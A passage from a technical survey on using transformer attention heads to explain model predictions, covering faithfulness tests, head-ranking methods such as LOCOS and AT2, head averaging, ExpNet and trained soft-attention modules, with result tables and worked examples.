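| Learned by the simple model itself | 0.699 | 0.888 |
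| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.700 |

The film reviews are better evidence than the diabetes task. On the reviews, the model trained to attend differently had an F1 of 0.905, as good as the original, but its attention weights were much less useful to the simple model. On diabetes, its F1 dropped to 0.690, so its weights may be poor partly because it was a worse model. On the anaemia task, its weights did as well as the original model's.

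Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one. Their third test leans towards plausibility, since it shows that the weights pick out words that are informative for the task in general, but not that the LSTM relied on them.

The choice of tasks matters too. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) argues that the negative results may not generalize to other tasks, because they came mostly from text classification, where these networks hardly need attention. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to train models with different attention for question answering and for judging whether one sentence implies another, but failed.

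Some of this carries over to a single transformer head, although none of these experiments tested one. In the older networks, the whole text had to pass through one attention layer. A head in RoBERTa-base is one of 144, and each layer also passes on its input directly, so changing one head's weights should matter even less. The contrast between networks with and without mixing suggests that heads in early layers are easier to interpret than heads in late layers. Wiegreffe and Pinter's first test is easy to adapt by fixing the chosen head's weights at 1/n and checking whether the classifier's output changes, though the output may stay the same because other heads carry the same information.

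Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, studied the same question in language models that write from left to right. They increased the attention on articles, prepositions and punctuation in every head. Predictions hardly changed in GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B and seemed to get worse in LLaMA-3.2-3B, while the effects in OPT-1.3B roughly cancelled out. They conclude that these tokens contribute through the information in their vectors, and that how much attention the tokens receive matters little.

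The experiment is a fairly weak test of that. Attention on these tokens rose by 16% to 24%, but in LLaMA-3.2-1B it went only from 0.0112 to 0.0139 per token. Dangal and Shakya checked the increase at a distance of five tokens, but not at the longer distances where they looked for changes in predictions.

### Ranking heads by what they write

Two heads can have identical attention matrices and contribute different information, because each has its own value and output matrices. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, rank heads by this contribution. Their method, LOCOS, measures how much a head raises the score of the correct next token y by reading from position j:

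φ_j = A_ij · u_yᵀ W^O v_j

Here i is the position from which the model predicts the next token, and W^O v_j is the vector the head produces from position j. The model scores each possible next token by the dot product of the model's final vector with that token's vector u, so taking the dot product of the head's contribution with u_y measures how much the head adds to the correct answer's score.

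In their illustration, the answer is "Yuki" and the clue in the text is "Eiffel Tower". Head A puts 0.30 of its attention on the clue, but its output is unrelated to "Yuki", so its φ is about 0. Head B puts only 0.08 of its attention on the clue, but its φ is 1.3. Ranking by attention picks head A, while LOCOS picks head B.

To score a head, they hide a sentence with the clue in a long text, add up φ over that sentence and subtract the amount from an equally long stretch of the rest. They then average over many questions. To test the ranking, they disabled the top heads by replacing their queries with an average query. The table shows how well Qwen3-8B then answered new questions of this type, measured by overlap with the correct answer (ROUGE-L, from 0 to 1):

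| How the 50 disabled heads were chosen | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| None disabled | 0.401 |
| Attention to words that the model copies | 0.292 |
| Attention, with the same subtraction as LOCOS | 0.148 |
| LOCOS | 0.000 |

Disabling random heads hardly changed the result. About half of LOCOS's advantage over the copying method comes from the subtraction, which also works with plain attention, and the other half comes from measuring what the heads write. In Gemma-3-27B, plain attention with the subtraction found heads that mattered more than those LOCOS found. Disabling 20 of them lowered ROUGE-L to 0.118, while disabling 20 LOCOS heads lowered it to 0.369. On other tests of long texts, disabling the LOCOS heads did the most damage in only 6 of 12 combinations of model and test.

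Disabling heads that push towards the right answer might hurt the model's answers for that reason alone. To test this, Gema and colleagues also disabled heads that push just as strongly towards it but mostly while attending to other parts of the text, and the model answered about as well as before.

The top heads matter mainly as a group. Disabling five of them lowered ROUGE-L only to 0.321. Gema and colleagues also ranked heads by swapping activations between runs, and this ranking shared only 2 of its top 10 heads with the LOCOS ranking in Qwen3-8B and 3 in Gemma-3-12B. One likely limitation is that LOCOS counts only what a head adds directly to the final vector, so it can miss an early head whose output matters because later heads use it.

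A similar measure should work for a sentence classifier, with the direction that separates "uncertain" from "certain" in place of u_y. Each token would get a signed score, which would be negative for a word that pushes the classifier towards "certain". For heads in the last layer, the score would be close to the token's real effect on the output. For earlier heads, it would leave out any effect that passes through later layers.

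### Choosing a head by human marks

Bujel and colleagues choose a head without considering the value vectors, the output matrix or the later layers, so they could choose a head like head A. They say that their evaluation measures plausibility and that how to test faithfulness is an open question.

Searching many heads makes a misleading match more likely. RoBERTa may well have a head that attends to hedges because this helped it predict missing words during pretraining. Fine-tuning changes many heads only a little, so this head could still have the highest MAP even if the classifier decides in some other way. With the classifier that relied on "results", such a head would highlight "may", and someone checking the classifier would think it relied on the hedge.

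A useful check is to run the same selection on RoBERTa before fine-tuning, or after fine-tuning on shuffled sentence labels. If the best MAP is almost as high, the scores mostly reflect general language patterns the model learned in pretraining. Bujel and colleagues report no such comparison.

Another check is to delete the words the head highlights and compare the drop in the classifier's probability with the drop from deleting the same number of random words. But a large average drop is not enough for an audit. If the classifier relies on hedges in most sentences, a head that always highlights hedges will pass, even though it is wrong about the sentences where the classifier uses a shortcut. The test therefore has to include texts where the words people mark differ from the words the classifier is known to use, for example because someone planted a shortcut in its training data.

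## Combining several heads or learning their weights

A word's score can also draw on several heads. One can average their scores, learn how much each head should count, or train a separate scoring module on top of the model. These methods differ in what they require beyond a single pass over each text:

| Method | Labelled words | Extra model runs | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all heads | None | None | No |
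| Average of the best few heads | A few hundred texts | None | No |
| Head weights learned from removed tokens | None | About 64,000, once | No |
| Head weights learned from human marks | Thousands of sentences, possibly from other tasks | None | No |
| Scoring module inside the model | Only to tune settings | None | Yes |

### Averaging all heads

Averaging every head in the model requires no labels and no choice of head, but the useful heads are often a small minority. In Treviso and colleagues' translation model, only 21 of the 384 heads reached an AUC of 0.70, so they would supply about 5% of the average. Many heads also give high weight to the same tokens, such as the first token or the full stop, so averaging doesn't cancel out their errors as it mostly would if the errors were independent.

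Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that in earlier tests, average attention identified the parts of a prompt that influenced the answer quite well in some language models and very badly in others. Phi-3.5-mini is one of the models where it does badly. For the question about the shortest field goal, the average over its heads gave the highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token, although one of those heads put high weight on the three distances.

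Averaging only the last layer's heads is also unreliable. In *Learning to Explain*, this average agreed with human marks better than random marking did for sentiment and hate speech, but did worse for ungrammatical sentences, with an F1 of 0.353 against 0.387 for random marking.

### Averaging the best few heads

With labelled development data, one can rank the heads as before and average the scores of the top few instead of keeping only the first. Suppose three heads each give "may" a score of 0.40, but each gives 0.45 to a different wrong word and 0.05 to the other two wrong words. No single head ranks "may" first, but the average does, with 0.40 for "may" and about 0.18 for each wrong word. If all three heads gave 0.45 to the same wrong word, the average would still rank that word first.

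Most of the benefit of averaging comes from the first few heads. Suppose the heads are equally good and the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.5. Averaging K heads then shrinks the typical error to √((1 + 0.5(K − 1))/K) of its original size, which is 77% for five heads, 74% for ten and 71% for 144. In practice, heads further down the ranking are worse, so adding them can make the average less accurate. This fits Lin and colleagues' finding that the gain for their confidence scores peaked at around ten heads.

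Rei and colleagues tested this in COMETKIWI, a system that rates machine translations and locates the errors in them. They split the labelled translations for each language pair into a development half and a test half, each with about 500 translations. For each pair, they averaged the scores of the five heads that did best on the development half. Each head's score was its attention multiplied by the norm of the value vector's gradient.

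They used two underlying models, InfoXLM with 384 heads and RemBERT with 576. For five language pairs, the word labels came from an editor's corrections, and for three others, experts had marked the errors. The results are averages of AUC, average precision and the share of wrong words found among the top K:

| Model and labels | Best head | Best five | Best five, soft Head Mix | Best five, sparse Head Mix |
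|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoXLM, editor's corrections | 0.563 | 0.588 | 0.579 | 0.595 |
| InfoXLM, experts' marks | 0.524 | 0.563 | 0.553 | 0.547 |
| RemBERT, editor's corrections | 0.577 | 0.598 | 0.603 | 0.604 |
| RemBERT, experts' marks | 0.485 | 0.525 | 0.526 | 0.522 |

The average of five heads beat the best single head for all eight language pairs in both models, though only by two to four points out of 100. Averaging also adds almost no computation.

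A plain average of scores gives sharp heads more influence than flat ones. If one head gives a wrong word 0.80 and "may" 0, while four heads give "may" 0.15 and the wrong word 0.05, the wrong word has the higher average, 0.20 to 0.12, although four of the five heads ranked "may" higher. Averaging ranks would avoid this but would also discard how confident each head is, so it's worth comparing the two methods on development data.

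The last two columns of the table involve Head Mix, a change to the model that gives every head a learned weight. The model builds its vector for the text as

H_mix = λ Σ_ℓ β_ℓ Σ_h γ_ℓh h_ℓh

where h_ℓh is the output of head h in layer ℓ, β_ℓ is the weight of the layer, γ_ℓh is the weight of the head within its layer, and λ is an overall scale. The β weights sum to 1 over the layers, and the γ weights sum to 1 within each layer. The model learns all of them while it learns to rate whole translations, so they require no labelled words, though they do require retraining. The soft version computes the weights with a softmax. The sparse version uses a similar function that can set some of them to exactly zero.

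Head Mix improved results slightly on the editor's corrections, except for the soft version with InfoXLM, and made little difference or made them worse on the experts' marks. A more interesting use would be to find good heads without labelled words. Rei and colleagues needed a way to do this for translations from English into Yoruba, for which they had no development data. They used the heads that appeared most often in the top fives of the other language pairs. They suggested the Head Mix weights as an alternative, but did not test whether heads with large weights locate errors well. A large weight may be a poor guide, because a head with short output vectors needs a larger weight to have the same effect on the mix.

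Others choose the heads anew for each text, as *RCStat* (2025) does with a statistic that needs no labels.

Averaging heads cannot add information that none of them contains. *The Inside Story* (Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2023) used the top five heads throughout, because earlier work had found this consistently better than using one. It compared two systems that rate a translation using the original sentence and a human translation. One of them, UniTE, reads all three texts together, so its heads can link a word in the translation to its counterpart in the other texts. For UniTE, gradient-scaled attention was the best way to find translation errors, with an AUC of 0.693.

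COMET encodes the source, the machine translation and the human translation separately, so no head can compare them. In COMET, matching each word's vector in the machine translation to the most similar vector in the human translation gave a slightly higher AUC than attention (0.679 versus 0.669). It also ranked more of the wrong words in the top K (0.352 versus 0.295).

### Learning head weights from removed tokens

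Giving five heads equal weight and the others none is a crude choice. Cohen-Wang and colleagues instead learn one coefficient for every head, in a method called AT2. They fit the coefficients to what happens when the model loses access to parts of its prompt, so the method requires no human marks:

1. Collect 2,000 prompts and let the model answer them.
2. For each prompt, remove every context token with probability 1/2, and record the probability that the model now gives to its original answer. Do this 32 times.
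3. In the full prompt, measure how much attention each context token receives from the tokens of the answer, in every head separately.
4. Give each context token j the score s_j = Σ_h θ_h a_hj, where a_hj is its attention in head h and θ_h is the coefficient of that head.
5. For each removal, add up the scores of the tokens that remain. This sum is the prediction of how probable the answer still is.
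6. Adjust the coefficients until the predictions correlate as strongly as possible with the recorded probabilities, which are first converted to a scale without upper or lower limits.

The a_hj in step 3 is the received-attention score averaged over only the answer's rows. To remove a token, Cohen-Wang and colleagues block all attention to it, which leaves the other tokens in their places. All coefficients start equal, so the method begins as a plain average and moves away from it only as far as needed to fit the data. Coefficients can become negative, so a head that attends almost only to sinks could cancel some of the sink attention in other heads.

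Step 2 takes 64,000 runs of the model, but only once. Scoring a new text then requires only its attention weights and the finished coefficients. If a fast implementation did not store the attention weights, recomputing them takes less than half the time of one ordinary run. Fitting a new set of token scores to every text instead takes at least 32 runs per text to reach similar quality. AT2 therefore takes less computation in total after about 2,000 texts.

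#### Two measures of quality

Cohen-Wang and colleagues judge token scores by two measures of faithfulness. The top-k drop is the fall in the answer's log-probability after removing the k highest-scoring tokens. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of removing tokens at random, so it depends on the scores of all tokens, not just the top few.

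Suppose the context consists of the three tokens "museum", "opens" and "nine", and the model answers "nine" with a probability of 0.90. Head A places 0.10, 0.20 and 0.60 of its attention on the three tokens, and head B places 0.70, 0.10 and 0.10. If AT2 has learned a coefficient of 1 for head A and 0.1 for head B, the token scores are 0.17, 0.21 and 0.61. A plain average of the two heads gives 0.40, 0.15 and 0.35. Four random removals might turn out like this:

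| Tokens left | Actual probability | Sum of learned scores | Sum of average scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| museum, nine | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| opens, nine | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| nine | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| museum, opens | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.55 |

The learned scores put only the first two rows in the wrong order, which gives an LDS of 0.80. The plain average ranks the last row second, which gives an LDS of 0.40. Removing "nine", the token with the highest learned score, lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.10, a top-1 drop of ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20. Removing "museum", which has the highest plain average, lowers it only to 0.80, a drop of ln(0.90/0.80) = 0.12.

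#### Results and transfer

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, using 400 examples from each of four datasets, one of news articles to summarize and three of questions. AT2 consistently beat plain averaging and a gradient method. It did about as well as fitting new scores to each text, which takes many removals per text, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where plain averaging did poorly. They got similar results when they used AT2 on a model that reasons before it answers, to find which parts of its earlier reasoning influenced the final response.

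AT2 scores can also be used to shorten prompts. Each HotpotQA question comes with several passages, only two of which are relevant. Keeping only the passages with the highest AT2 scores improved the model's answers more than choosing passages by plain averaging or by scores fitted to each text with 32 removals.

No layer stood out in all models. In Phi-3.5-mini, the large coefficients were concentrated in the middle layers, while in Llama-3.1-8B they were spread fairly evenly.

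Cohen-Wang and colleagues learned one set of coefficients on each test dataset's own training examples and another on Dolly 15k, a general collection of instructions. The two did about equally well, which is the best evidence so far against the claim that attention-based scores don't carry over to new data. By comparison, Lin and colleagues' heads lost 35% to 70% of their gain when they were moved from CoQA to other questions.

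Two differences may explain the contrast. AT2 weighs all heads together, so it depends less on any one of them. The examples used from Dolly 15k are also varied, including summaries, questions and requests to extract information, whereas CoQA contains a single type of task. The result is also about which tokens influence the model, so it doesn't show that one set of coefficients would match human marks of both grammatical errors and hedges.

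AT2 has limits that more training data would not remove. Its predictions are sums, so it misses interactions between tokens, such as the overlap between "dull" and "tedious" in the earlier film review. It also cannot separate the evidence for the token the model writes from the evidence for likely alternatives. If a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, it probably attends to the evidence for both, even when it writes "cat".

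The method should work for a sentence classifier such as RoBERTa-base, with 144 coefficients and the probability of "uncertain" in place of the answer's probability. The scores would reflect what the classifier uses, whether or not a person would mark it, so they should highlight "results" for the classifier that relied on that word.

### The same method on images

*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to models that reason about images. The method divides each image into 16 to 128 regions that correspond roughly to objects or blocks of text, hides random sets of regions 32 times per example, and learns one weight per head from 2,000 examples. The paper tests the method on four models and five types of task: mathematics, science, documents, code and general photographs.

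They also measured the effect of using one task type's weights on another. The table shows the results for Qwen3-VL-8B, averaged over the five types, or over all 20 combinations where the weights come from another type.

| Source of the region scores | LDS | Top-5 drop |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| Plain average of all heads | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Weights learned on another type of task | 0.59 | 0.58 |
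| Weights learned on the same type | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Weights learned on a mixture of all five | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.71 | 0.89 |

Random scores probably have an LDS well above zero because they are all positive, so their sum grows with the number of visible regions, as does the probability of the answer. The plain average looks even worse in comparison, since its LDS of 0.40 is only a little higher than that of random scores.

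Relevance propagation was about as faithful as the learned weights but took 2.6 seconds for every ten tokens of the model's answer, compared with 0.024 seconds for the learned weights.

On a new type of task, Kang and colleagues' weights kept a little over half of their gain over plain averaging, by both LDS and top-5 drop. The loss was largest between mathematics and documents, whose images look very different. The paper describes most weights as keeping 75% to 90% of their performance, but that figure includes the 0.40 that plain averaging already gets.

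Training on a mixture recovered the lost performance, which supports the idea that AT2's coefficients transferred because Dolly 15k is varied. But the mixture included examples of every type in the test, so this result doesn't show that the weights work on unfamiliar material. A better test used radiology images, which were absent from the training data. The weights reached an LDS of 0.67 on these images, compared with 0.41 for plain averaging and 0.66 for relevance propagation.

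With 100 training examples, the learned weights reached 65% of the performance they had with 10,000, and with 1,000 they reached 95%. Replacing the weighted sum with a small neural network raised the share of variance explained (R²) only from 0.65 to 0.67, although the network had 256 times as many parameters. So a weighted sum captures most of the information in the attention weights about the effect of removing a region, at least in this setting.

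Each model needs its own head weights, because head numbers are arbitrary and there is no reason to expect heads with the same number to behave alike in different models.

Neither Cohen-Wang and colleagues nor Kang and colleagues compare the learned weights with the best single head or the best five. They show that learned weights are much better than plain averaging, which is a weak baseline. A few well-chosen heads might do nearly as well with far fewer runs.

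### Learning head weights from human marks

If the aim is to match human marks, one can fit the weights to those marks directly. *Learning to Explain* does this with a network called ExpNet. For every token, ExpNet takes 24 numbers from BERT's last layer: the attention from [CLS] to the token and from the token to [CLS] in each of the 12 heads. A hidden layer of 16 units turns these into the probability that a person would mark the token. The network has 417 parameters, and BERT stays unchanged.

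The tests cover sentiment, grammar and hate speech. In each test, ExpNet learned from the marked words of two tasks and then scored the words of the third. It needed between about 8,400 and 14,000 marked sentences for this, but none from the new task. A language model had marked the training sentences for sentiment and grammar, which made them cheap to obtain. The table shows F1 for single tokens:

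| Method | Sentiment | Grammar | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random marking | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.293 |
| Average of the last layer's heads | 0.327 | 0.353 | 0.362 |
| Best of twelve existing methods | 0.350 | 0.356 | 0.396 |
| ExpNet | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 |
| ExpNet, attention from [CLS] only | 0.397 | 0.391 | 0.484 |
| ExpNet, attention to [CLS] only | 0.269 | 0.384 | 0.503 |

ExpNet had the highest F1 on all three tasks, ahead of LIME and several gradient methods, but this lead overstates how much better it ranks words. The existing methods had to mark a fixed number of words in every sentence: three for sentiment, nine for hate speech and 15 for grammar. ExpNet marks every word with a probability above 0.5, so the number can vary from sentence to sentence.

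The fixed number probably matters most for grammar. The sentences come from CoLA, a collection of mostly short examples from linguistics publications. In a sentence of 15 words or fewer, a method that must mark 15 words marks all of them, so its ranking makes no difference. That would explain why all twelve existing methods scored between 0.323 and 0.356. Random marking scored 0.387 in a single run, which may be partly luck, since it shouldn't beat marking everything. ExpNet's result for grammar is also uncertain because the test set had only 161 sentences. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.389 to 0.547.

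AUROC doesn't depend on how many words a method marks, and on this measure ExpNet led only for sentiment. Some gradient methods ranked the words slightly better for grammar and hate speech. Much of ExpNet's advantage may therefore come from marking the right number of words. That is still valuable, since the chosen head in Bujel and colleagues' experiments failed to do this.

The last two rows of the table show that adding inputs can make results worse. For hate speech, either half of the attention weights worked better than both halves together. For grammar, the two halves complemented each other, and for sentiment, almost all of the performance came from the attention from [CLS]. One could use labels from the new task to pick the better version, but the method would then no longer be label-free for that task.

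Each task had its own BERT, fine-tuned separately from the same pretrained model, and ExpNet identifies heads only by their number. It worked on a new task, so the heads in the last layer must have kept enough of their function across fine-tuning runs for the same ExpNet weights to work. This is somewhat surprising, because fine-tuning changes the last layers most. The trained ExpNet should fail on a BERT pretrained from different random weights, because the heads would be in a different order.

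### Training a scoring module into the model

All these methods take the attention weights of a finished model as they are. Rei and Søgaard's soft attention instead makes the scores part of the classifier. Bujel and colleagues place the module on top of RoBERTa. It takes the final vector t_i of each token and computes a score between 0 and 1:

ã_i = σ(w · tanh(W t_i + b) + b′)

where W, w, b and b′ are learned. It then turns the scores into weights that sum to 1, and builds a vector for the whole sentence:

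a_i = ã_i^β / Σ_k ã_k^β and c = Σ_i a_i t_i

The classifier uses c, not the [CLS] vector, so training it to classify sentences also trains the word scores. The exponent β controls how sharp the weights are. It is 1 in plain soft attention and 2 in weighted soft attention.

Suppose "may" has a score of 0.9 and nine other words have 0.3 each. With β = 1, "may" supplies 0.9/(0.9 + 2.7) = 25% of the sentence vector. With β = 2, it supplies 0.81/(0.81 + 0.81) = 50%, and with β = 4, 90%. Raising a word's score therefore changes the sentence vector more when β is larger, which strengthens the training signal for separating the words that matter from the rest.

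The exponent matters more for RoBERTa than for the older network. RoBERTa's many layers of attention spread information across the sentence before its vectors reach the module, so the classifier can do well while drawing equally on every word. Hedges that can span a whole sentence, such as "either … or", make this worse. The exponent makes equal scores a less likely outcome of training but does not rule them out, since equal scores give equal weights whatever β is.

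Bujel and colleagues tried values of β from 1 to 4 and chose 2, because it improved the word labels on development data without hurting sentence classification. Setting β therefore used labelled words, but the method needs none for training or for its threshold of 0.5. The method ranked words better than the chosen head on all three datasets, though only narrowly on BEA 2019. Its F1 on whole sentences was also higher than that of ordinary RoBERTa, at 85.62 compared with 84.51 on FCE and 87.20 compared with 86.66 on CoNLL 2010. Training took about an hour on one graphics card.

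The module is also more directly connected to the output than a single head is, because the classifier receives the text only through c. A token with a weight near zero has almost no direct effect on the decision. But t_i mixes information from several words, so a high weight can still fall on the wrong word.

#### Failure on long documents

Weighted soft attention worked on single sentences but failed on long texts. Bujel, Caines and colleagues put it on top of Longformer and trained it on whole film reviews. The classifier was accurate, with an F1 above 93, but most of the word scores were close to 1, and they were about as good as random scores.

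They trace the failure to the two extra training terms, which act only on the highest and lowest scores in each text. Those two tokens make up a tenth of a 20-token sentence but only 0.25% of an 800-token review. Over all of training, only about 5% of tokens received a signal from these terms, and the other tokens' scores stayed near their starting values.

Their remedy, ranked soft attention, trains every token. It pushes the top k% of scores in each document towards the document's label and all the others towards 0. The value of k can come from the share of words that people marked, which brings back a small need for labels. A second change is to run RoBERTa on each sentence separately and combine the tokens of all sentences only in the scoring module. The table gives MAP on the film reviews:

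| Method | Positive reviews | Negative reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 8.46 | 9.90 |
| Longformer, weighted soft attention | 7.81 | 10.59 |
| Longformer, ranked soft attention | 11.97 | 16.44 |
| RoBERTa by sentence, ranked soft attention | 26.82 | 29.78 |

Running RoBERTa on one sentence at a time helped more than the new training signal did. This is probably because the model then cannot move information between sentences, so a high score has to fall in the sentence that contains the evidence.

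The restriction hurts document classification more when the classifier needs the wider context. On reviews, the F1 for whole documents was only two or three points lower than with weighted soft attention on Longformer. On essays by learners of English, where the task was to tell weaker writers from stronger ones, it fell from 89.34 to 81.32. The word scores for the essays were only slightly better than those of ranked soft attention on Longformer, with a MAP of 19.67 compared with 18.82.
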